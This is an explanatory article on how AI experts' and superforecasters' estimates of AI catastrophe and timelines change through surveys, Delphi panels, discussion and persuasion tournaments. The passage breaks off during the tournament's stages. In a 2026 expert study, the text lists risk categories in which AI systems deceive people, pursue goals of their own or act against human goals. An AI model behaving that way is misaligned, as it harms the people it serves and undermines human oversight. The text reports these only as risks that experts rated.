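# How AI experts' risk and timeline estimates change under deliberation and argument exposure

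## How are AI experts usually asked, and what could deliberation change?

Researchers have no series of past cases from which to estimate how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might become or how soon it will arrive, so they ask experts. An expert may estimate the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Experts may also give timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

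Most published figures come from one-shot surveys, which each person answers once and alone, without feedback or a later score for accuracy. A smaller set of studies uses deliberation, in which people exchange reasons or see each other's estimates and may then revise their own. Comparing the two helps show how much thought went into the survey figures. If experts abandon their estimates once someone argues with them, the survey probably recorded first impressions. Estimates that stay the same may be better founded, though people can also cling to a first impression.

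### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known one-shot survey of AI researchers. The first wave was in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the October 2023 wave. The survey team tried to email everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and one journal). They found 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The respondents were AI researchers with no known skill at forecasting, and few specialised in the dangers of AI. Only 10.3% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought more about this tended to give somewhat higher risk estimates.

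The team paid each respondent $50 or an equivalent reward and estimated that the questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. It also covered forecasts for particular tasks, timelines and views on safety research, so the typical respondent is unlikely to have spent more than a minute or two on extinction. To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions, so most questions received well under 2,778 answers.

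Extinction came up twice. Nearly all respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms humans at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Each respondent also received one of three narrower questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which covers futures where people survive but lose control of their fate.

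| Subject of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, no date given | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

On the undated question, the mean is more than three times the median of 5%, because a sizeable minority of respondents gave far higher figures. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points. Saying that "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" therefore reports the median accurately but leaves out how widely their answers varied.

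For timelines, each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, giving a function F_i(t), the chance that person i assigns to the milestone by year t. They averaged the n curves,

F(t) = (1/n) × [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)],

and read off the year in which the average reaches 50%. For "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, that year was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 wave. The same curve reached 10% in 2027. A second group of respondents considered the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. There the average reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116, a gap of about seventy years between two similar questions that shows how far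 wording can shift answers.

Critics have questioned who answered the survey as well as what it asked. One concern is that people alarmed about AI were more willing to take part. Katja Grace, who has led every wave, replied in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's method that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Grace also considered a worst case in which the least worried 5% of the sample left early and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the later extinction question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

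That reasoning is sound for people who started the questionnaire, but it doesn't apply to the 85% who never replied. Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers responded at 61% of the overall rate, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median estimate of extinction risk, so the shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on that figure. But public information can't show whether, within a group such as industry researchers, non-respondents hold different opinions from respondents.

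Researchers still use these figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the same undated question and compared their answers with those 1,321 human answers from three years earlier. Grace ran another wave of the survey in 2024, but said in October 2025 that its results were still to come.

### Newer surveys ask other questions

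In a larger survey published since, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* analyses 4,260 responses, collected in June and July 2024, from people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. The group objects to the AI Impacts design because asking for a forecast treats researchers as though they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* included a related complaint from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat.

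O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Another 4% gave answers in a separate category, alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems keep to human values and stay under human direction. Overall, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or equal the risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater.

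These results are compatible with the AI Impacts figures, although they appear to show far less concern. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The London survey shows what researchers put first when nobody prompts them, which helps in judging how much attention they had given to extinction before a questionnaire raised it, but it cannot replace the 2023 probabilities. It also had a lower response rate. The 7.6% that the group reports counts every survey started, while the 4,260 usable ones come to about 4% of the 99,516 invitations.

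The survey also had no question about timelines. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% of respondents thought AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or beats people at most tasks, while 24% disagreed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. People with quite different probabilities in mind could share that policy opinion.

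### Why superforecasters serve as a comparison

Experts in AI are not necessarily good forecasters. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this about their own respondents, citing earlier research in which subject-matter experts forecast poorly. Studies of AI risk therefore often also recruit superforecasters, generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team co-led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which used it for roughly the top 2% of its forecasters. The team competed in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015.

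Superforecasters have habits that AI experts may lack, such as starting from how often similar events have happened and revising their estimates in small steps. They also tend to give much lower estimates of AI risk. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) cites the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for participants recruited for their knowledge of AI was 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%, so a slightly different set of experts could have produced a noticeably different median.

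The superforecasters' lower estimate is not necessarily the more accurate one. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within two years, where feedback was quick and past frequencies were informative. Nobody has a track record on extinction by 2100. The comparison is useful because the two groups have different strengths and disagree widely, so researchers can study what happens when they talk to each other.

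### What can move an estimate

An expert's estimate may fall from 10% in a survey to 4% after a workshop for any of several reasons, each with different implications for the original answer.

More time to think can change an expert's estimate even without new information or disagreement. Someone who answered 10% on instinct might later split the question into steps: a 60% chance that anyone builds a sufficiently capable system, a 30% chance that its developers then fail to control it, and a 20% chance that the failure is beyond recovery. Multiplying these gives 3.6%. Grace and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened in their questionnaire. Respondents considered four specific occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, before giving a date for automating all labour, and working through these examples may have pushed that date later.

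Other people's arguments can raise considerations that an expert might never have reached alone. Argument exposure means reading or hearing a case for or against a claim, with or without a chance to reply. There is some reason to expect it to affect AI experts' estimates. When the AI Impacts team asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Some of those respondents may never have encountered those concerns in a form that a well-informed colleague would defend.

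Seeing other people's estimates can also change an expert's own, even when no reasons are given. Suppose an expert at 50% learns that the median colleague is at 5%, and comes down to 20%. The expert may have reasonably concluded that so many informed people probably know something, or may have been uncomfortable being the outlier. The data would look identical in both cases. Feedback of this kind would surprise many researchers. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, 44% of the same 671 respondents said "not much", although the forecasts varied enormously.

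New events can change estimates even without any discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters who answer repeated surveys. Both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The organizers of a workshop held in those months could easily have attributed that rise to the workshop.

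Researchers could isolate each influence. They could ask the same people twice with an uneventful week in between, circulate only the arguments or only the figures, or question a panel again after a year without contact. In practice, most procedures combine these influences. In the Delphi method, participants give anonymous estimates over several rounds, and organisers report the group's answers and reasons back between rounds, so time, arguments and numbers all affect the estimates together. When the rounds stretch over months, events affect them too.

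Scoring belongs beside these four as a condition under which people answer. It supplies no information about AI, but it gives people a motive to be careful. The $50 in the AI Impacts survey was the same for a thoughtful answer and a careless one. A forecasting tournament pays for accuracy instead, commonly with the Brier score, a penalty equal to (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who truly believes in a 5% chance and states p expects a penalty of

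0.05 × (1 − p)² + 0.95 × p².

The expected penalty is smallest, at 0.0475, when p is exactly 5%, so an expert who believes 5% does best by saying so. Stating 20% raises the penalty to 0.07, but stating 1% raises it only to 0.0491. The rule therefore gives experts little incentive to distinguish 1% from 5%, and much of the dispute about AI catastrophe is in that range.

Extinction is a harder case because no one would be left to collect a reward for predicting it, and a forecast for 2100 will resolve too late for most participants. Organisers can instead use intersubjective scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to make an effort, but it ties the reward to other people's opinions, which may be wrong.

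### How to measure a change

There are at least three ways to measure whether deliberation changed people's minds. Movement within persons is the difference between a person's estimates before and after deliberation. The gap between groups is the distance between, for example, the median expert's estimate and the median superforecaster's. The spread within a group is how much its members' estimates differ from each other. Convergence, a fall in the distance between the estimates of two people or groups, can occur on one of these measures but not on another.

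Take five imaginary experts who estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, talk for a day, and estimate it again.

| | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 3% | +2 |
| Expert B | 2% | 4% | +2 |
| Expert C | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Expert D | 20% | 8% | −12 |
| Expert E | 50% | 12% | −38 |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Mean | 15.6% | 6.4% | −9.2 |

The discussion left the median unchanged and cut the mean by more than half, but neither statistic captures most of what happened. Four of the five people changed their estimates, two of them upward, and the gap between the lowest and highest estimates shrank from 49 points to 9. The fall in the mean comes mostly from Expert E, who accounts for 38 of the 46 points by which the total dropped. Like the 2023 survey, the imaginary starting figures have a median of 5% and a mean near 16%, so the mean in such a survey could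 fall steeply if only a small, very worried minority reconsidered.

Individual estimates can also change without affecting the group's summary statistics. If Expert A had gone from 1% to 50% and Expert E from 50% to 1%, the median, mean and spread would all have stayed the same, and only a record of each expert's estimates would have shown the change.

When probabilities are small, researchers must also choose whether to compare estimates in percentage points or as ratios. The tournament medians of 3% and 0.38% are 2.62 points apart, and one is about eight times the other. If both groups halved their estimates, the gap in points would also halve, which could look like convergence, but the experts' median would still be about eight times as high. The changes made by Experts A and E are closer in size as ratios than in points, since A tripled an estimate and E cut one to about a quarter. A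 study that reports convergence should state which scale it used.

### What spoils a before-and-after comparison

In the simplest design, researchers ask people for an estimate, let them deliberate, and ask again. The two answers can differ for several reasons unrelated to the deliberation.

When the subject is AI, news during the study is the most obvious other reason that participants' estimates might change. Grace and colleagues report that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety all appeared in the year before their 2023 survey. Participants in a long discussion held over those months could have been reacting to these events as well as to each other. Studies that last an afternoon largely avoid this problem, but they give people little time to reflect.

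Dropouts can shift a group's mean and median estimates even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose that Expert E leaves before the second round and the other four repeat their first answers. The mean falls from 15.6% to 7% and the median from 5% to 3.5%. Researchers can remove this false movement by comparing only matched respondents, people who answered the same question on both dates. But this leaves a narrower sample, since those with the patience to finish may also be those most willing to compromise.

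Participants may also wish to please the organisers. The AI Impacts team could keep its invitation vague, but organisers can't hide a project's purpose when they ask participants for a number, have them argue about it, and then ask for the number again. Polite participants may shift their estimates a little to show that the conversation was worthwhile. Others may be too proud to change an estimate they have begun to doubt, especially where colleagues can see who said what. Letting participants give their second answers privately reduces both pressures but doesn't remove them.

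Who attends an event affects how far its results apply to other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at a Harvard University event, with a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The audience's mean estimate before the event was already 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The pollsters attribute the gap partly to the self-selected audience, and partly to a changed question, a different answer format and more than two years of AI progress. How such an audience responds to a debate is therefore weak evidence of how the researchers would have responded.

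A control group deals with several of these problems at once. Organisers assign some people at random to deliberate and others to answer on the same two dates without deliberating, then subtract one change from the other:

effect = (after − before, with deliberation) − (after − before, without it).

If the mean estimate fell by 9.2 points among those who deliberated and by 4 points in the control group, the discussion accounts for about 5.2 points of the drop, and news or second thoughts account for the rest. This subtraction works poorly if more people drop out of one group than the other. It also doesn't remove the effect of politeness, because only those who deliberated might change their answers to be polite to others in the discussion.

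Control groups matter most when organisers choose participants for their extreme views. People's answers vary somewhat from day to day, so a group selected for very high or very low estimates will include some people who happened to answer more extremely than usual. When asked again, they tend to give answers closer to the middle. Two opposed camps can therefore move closer together even if neither has persuaded the other, and only a comparison with similar people who never met to discuss the question would reveal this.

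## What do feedback and discussion usually do to expert estimates?

Since the 1950s, researchers have compared people's estimates before and after feedback or discussion, mostly outside AI. They often used questions whose answers they already knew, so they could check whether the estimates moved closer to the truth as well as closer to each other. Nobody can yet check this for estimates of AI catastrophe, so these older experiments are the best available guide to what a change in those estimates probably means.

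### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. They wanted the judgement of a group of experts without the drawbacks of a meeting, in which senior or talkative people can sway everyone else. A Delphi study usually goes like this:

1. The organisers send every member of a panel the same questionnaire, and each member answers privately, often with reasons.
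2. The organisers remove the names and send the panel a summary of the answers.
3. Each member answers again and is free to keep or change the first estimate.
4. The organisers repeat the process for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers settle.
5. They report the mean or median of the last round as the panel's view.

According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), the summary given to members of a Delphi panel can contain individual estimates, statistics such as the average, or arguments. A study that gives members only the average can't show how arguments change estimates, because members who move towards the average haven't seen anyone's reasoning.

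In an experiment Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut US munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, a factor of 100. By the end of five questionnaires they ran from 167 to 360, a factor of about two, but nobody ever found out whether that range contained the right number.

Australian researchers developed the IDEA protocol, a newer procedure, largely for questions in conservation and biosecurity. Its name stands for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first look into the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. They then see everyone's figures under code names and discuss the differences with a facilitator's help. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second set of estimates,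 which the facilitator combines, usually with a simple average.

The main difference from Delphi is that the experts talk to each other directly. This brings back some of the social pressure that Dalkey and Helmer wanted to avoid, although the private second estimate limits it. But the experts can also quickly find out when they have understood a question differently. Suppose one puts the chance of AI causing a million deaths by 2030 at 1% and another at 20%. They might discover that the first counted only deaths that no human intended, while the second also counted deaths from weapons people built with AI. If they settle on the wider definition and the first expert goes up to 6%, the gap shrinks even though neither has changed any belief about AI.

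The facilitator doesn't ask for consensus, and experts can finish as far apart as they began. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) cites work by Hanea and colleagues (2021) and Fraser and colleagues (2023) in which discussion improved experts' calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. The experts in those studies all had the same background materials, so the improvement can't have come simply from sharing documents that some hadn't seen.

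### Feedback can narrow opinion without improving it

The best-known evidence against feedback comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They tested 144 students in Zürich in groups of 12. Each sat in a separate cubicle and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006.

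Participants estimated each answer five times in a row. On two of the questions they saw the group's average after every round, and on another two they saw all 12 individual estimates. On the remaining two, which served as a control, they learned nothing about the others' estimates. The researchers paid for every estimate within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones and nothing for agreeing with the group.

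Both kinds of feedback narrowed the spread of estimates, but the error of the group's combined estimate fell only slightly, and statistical tests only partly supported that fall. In the control condition, neither the spread nor the error changed much. Participants who had seen other people's answers also became more confident, although their group's estimate had become little more accurate.

Even the slight improvement may have depended on the choice of questions. The true number of murders was 198, and the typical first guess was a little low. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme values, was 174, but a few very high guesses raised the ordinary average to 838. Seeing that average would have pulled a typical participant upwards, which happened to be the right direction. If the typical guess had been too high, the same feedback would have made it worse.

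Estimates of AI risk are lopsided in much the same way. In the 2023 survey, a worried minority pulled the mean far above the median. If the organisers of a Delphi study reported that mean to the respondents, most would learn that their estimates were below average, and some would probably raise them. If the organisers reported the median instead, the most worried respondents' estimates would look unusually high. The panel's estimates could therefore rise or fall depending on which statistic the organisers chose, even if nobody made an argument.

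Other researchers doubt that the Zürich result is typical. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* calls the result surprising, because Rowe, Wright and McColl found in 2005 that feedback improved accuracy, whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. In an online game described in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed a proportion over three rounds with social feedback. The median participant's error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale from 0 to 100.

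These results conflict less than they seem to, because Lorenz and colleagues measured the error of the group's combined estimate, while the figures from the online game describe the errors of individuals. Individual estimates can become much more accurate without improving the combined estimate.

### Why agreement and accuracy are separate results

Lorenz and colleagues explain the difference with an identity called the diversity prediction theorem. For any set of estimates,

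(mean − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − mean)².

The group's collective error equals the average individual error minus the group's diversity, meaning how widely the estimates are spread around their own mean. If diversity falls, the collective error rises unless the average individual error falls by at least as much.

Take five people who are estimating a quantity whose true value is 100.

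| | First estimates | Everyone moves halfway to the mean | Everyone copies the person who said 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 60, 80, 100, 140, 170 | 85, 95, 105, 125, 140 | 140, 140, 140, 140, 140 |
| Mean | 110 | 110 | 140 |
| Average individual error | 1,700 | 500 | 1,600 |
| Diversity | 1,600 | 400 | 0 |
| Collective error | 100 | 100 | 1,600 |

When everyone moves halfway to the mean, the average individual error drops by 70%, but the group's mean is still 110, so its collective error is unchanged. If everyone instead copies one confident member, the group agrees completely and its collective error becomes 16 times as large, but the average individual error is still slightly lower than at the start.

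Agreement can also mislead somebody who consults the group. The first estimates run from 60 to 170, so a policymaker who saw them would conclude that the answer is very uncertain, and the truth lies well inside that range. If all five people moved halfway to the mean two more times after the move in the table, every estimate would be above 103 and the truth would lie outside the range. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in groups that start with a shared bias, where the estimates cluster more tightly around the biased value after people see each other's answers.

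A narrower spread of estimates is therefore weak evidence that AI experts have learned something about the risk. It may also be weak evidence that anyone has been persuaded, since the Zürich participants' estimates converged without their hearing any arguments.

### When discussion does improve accuracy

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017) that feedback alone can improve a group's estimates. They asked 1,360 people to estimate quantities such as the number of calories in a plate of food. After a first guess, participants saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise twice. In groups where everybody had the same number of connections, the group's estimate moved towards the truth, because participants with good first guesses tended to change them less and so pulled the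 others towards them.

In other groups, one person at the centre was connected to everyone else. These groups improved when the central person's guess was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and usually got worse otherwise. A later study by Becker and colleagues (2019), as summarised in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found that social influence increased accuracy and reduced polarisation even on questions where people had political biases.

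Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested face-to-face discussion with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires (*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, 2017). Participants first answered general-knowledge questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, agreed on answers to some of the questions after about a minute of discussion, and gave revised individual answers. The average of the groups' agreed answers was much more accurate than the average of the original individual answers. Even the combined answers of just four groups, or 20 people, were more accurate than the average of the thousands of original answers.

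This arrangement can work partly because the groups didn't influence each other. People within a group shared information and corrected obvious mistakes, and any errors that came out of their discussion could still cancel against the errors of other groups. At a single conference on AI risk, all the participants hear the same speakers, so there are no independent groups whose errors could cancel out.

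Neither experiment involved forecasting. The main evidence on forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned some of its volunteers to work alone and others to online teams. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the teams were on average 23% more accurate than the individuals in the first year. Team members could share news and question each other's reasoning, but they may also have worked harder because colleagues were watching, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes. Tetlock and Gardner also report that forecasters who joined teams of superforecasters in the second year became about 50% more accurate, but the project had chosen them for their earlier success, so discussion can't account for all of the improvement.

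Later work has tried to explain why influence helps in some experiments and not in others. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the results of an earlier experiment. In the model, whether influence helps depends on how diverse and accurate the starting estimates are. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and similarly found that the effect depends on how the starting estimates are distributed together with how far the network centres on a few people.

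This evidence suggests that AI experts who see each other's estimates will move closer together. Whether they also become more accurate depends on things nobody can currently observe. Becker's result would apply here only if the experts with the most accurate views of AI risk were also the least willing to change them. But people may be stubborn about AI for other reasons, such as having defended a position in public for years. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project also got quick feedback, which let them learn which teammates to trust.

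### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

Delphi panels were already forecasting AI in 1964, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published a RAND study in which panels of experts dated future inventions over several rounds. The median panellist expected a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150 at around 1990. No machine of that time came close, so several rounds of feedback did not prevent a large error.

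The largest recent example is about risks instead of dates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. According to the project's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included staff from the UK and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers, government policymakers and risk specialists from large companies. They work on the harms of AI, which few respondents to the AI Impacts survey did. Some of the 272 nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

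The panel answered three online questionnaires, in September, October and November 2025. For each risk in their area of expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, nobody introduces further measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Experts also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries are to each risk, and who is responsible for dealing with it. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

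Between rounds, the organisers sent the panel histograms of the ratings and the experts' anonymous comments, with summaries. A language model wrote at least some of these summaries, and one expert replied at length to a view it had summarised. The supplement includes examples of feedback on vulnerability from both later rounds, but its example on severity is labelled as coming from the third round. Experts may therefore have had only one chance to revise their probabilities of catastrophe after seeing what others thought.

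Saeri and colleagues set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the 2022 persuasion tournament, which required the death of more than 10% of humanity. They counted any outcome that involved more than one million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The table gives the average probability of such an outcome for the five risks the panel rated most severe overall.

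| Risk | Business as usual (95% confidence interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether or not anyone intends the harm. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was about 17% for misaligned AI (systems that act against human goals), falling to 9% with mitigations. Readers can't add these figures together, because several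 risks overlap and one disaster could count under more than one.

The financial threshold makes the probabilities hard to compare with estimates of extinction. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion, even in a future that was good for society overall. Several others wrote that scams or cyberattacks using AI already cost enough to qualify. Saeri and colleagues compare their figures with forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from earlier tournaments, and note that those used a threshold of about 800 million deaths. Differences in the participants' views may explain part of the gap, but the two sets of figures also describe very different events.

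### How far did the panel move?

Saeri and colleagues do not report how much the ratings changed between rounds or whether their spread narrowed. They collected the data needed for this comparison, which would show how deliberation affected the ratings. Because the data are public, other researchers could compare each expert's ratings across rounds.

The published comments show that at least some experts reconsidered. One had rated education "minimally vulnerable" to the risks of many AI systems interacting, but changed this to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other comments. Another raised scores for competitive dynamics after seeing the argument that racing could lead developers to cut corners on safety. Others kept their ratings, including an expert on false information who wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The team chose three to five comments per risk to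 illustrate different lines of reasoning, so counting them wouldn't show what share of the panel changed its mind.

Several features of the study would complicate a comparison between rounds. The later questionnaires came with each person's earlier answers already filled in, so an expert who skipped a question left the old answer in place, which would look the same as carefully reaffirming it. Only 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. The study had no control group of experts who answered three times without feedback, and relevant news continued to come out while it ran. One panellist justified a rating with testimony from a US Senate hearing in September 2025, the month of the first round.

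Saeri and colleagues do report how much experts agreed on vulnerability and responsibility. They counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself, although the supplement gives this second threshold as 50%. Experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", the top of the five-point scale, but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

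Part of that contrast is probably arithmetic. If the median is 5 on a scale that stops at 5, at least half the experts must have answered 5, so the panel has nearly met the second condition. A median of 3 doesn't imply that much agreement. In any case, agreement in the last round isn't evidence of convergence, because the experts may have agreed just as much in the first.

Saeri and colleagues didn't apply a consensus test to the probabilities of harm. Within these estimates, experts disagreed most sharply about how much probability to give catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical frequencies, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. The researchers conclude that Delphi exposes these disagreements without resolving them. They suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out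 why they differ, may resolve them, but they did not try it.

A likely reason for the difficulty is that Delphi gives experts little chance to question each other. A panellist can read that someone else expects AI systems to do week-long engineering tasks by 2030, but can't ask why this should lead to disaster or what evidence would count against it. More than a hundred people rated some of the risks, so few would have had the patience to read every comment.

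### Deliberation between language models

Schneider and Schramm tested a similar procedure on language models, which have no reputations to protect and don't drop out. Their experiment, published in December 2025, used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, three leading models at the time. The models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. All the questions had resolved by the time of the analysis, but they appeared after the models' training data ended.

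The models worked in groups of three. Each gave a probability and its reasons, then saw the whole group's forecasts and reasons and gave an updated probability. The researchers took the median of the three as the group's forecast. Some groups contained one copy of each model, and others contained three copies of the same model. The models also received background information drawn from comments on Metaculus. Either all three members received all of it, or each received a different part.

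Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy with log loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 60% to the correct outcome scores 0.51, and one who gave it 90% scores 0.11.

| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
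| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, and groups of identical models got slightly worse. Only the improvement with shared information was statistically significant, and it was small. Log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481, which corresponds to the typical probability on the correct outcome rising from 60.6% to 61.8%. The researchers did not adjust for running four tests. A common correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, which none of the four results meets.

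Deliberation improved forecasts by about the same amount whether or not each model held different facts. Schneider and Schramm had expected it to help most when the facts differed, since the models could then pool them. The facts may have been of little use, since giving a model more background information didn't significantly improve even its first, independent forecast. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about groups whose members do hold valuable private knowledge, as a panel of AI experts might.

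The groups made up of three copies of one model come close to a control condition. The copies share the same training, so reading each other's reasons is not very different from making a second attempt alone. If a second attempt were enough to improve a forecast, these groups should have improved too. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and that seeing a "peer" repeat a mistake gives a model no reason to correct it.

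## What happened when experts and superforecasters were paid to persuade each other?

The experts on the 2025 Delphi panel could read each other's comments but had little chance to argue back. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, put people who disagreed on the same teams and offered them money for changing each other's minds. Its 169 participants forecast the chance of catastrophe and extinction from AI, nuclear war and other causes. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) found "minimal convergence of beliefs" during the tournament. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

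The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, organised the tournament. It must have had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these two figures the other way round, but the same write-up lists 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk, which is more than the 80 it says took part.

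Only about 30 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. The others worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who worry about AI. The two groups therefore differed in social background as well as skill.

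### The four stages

As Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, participants saw more of other people's thinking at each stage:

1. Each person forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's forecasts.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the different fields. They discussed their forecasts and could revise them.
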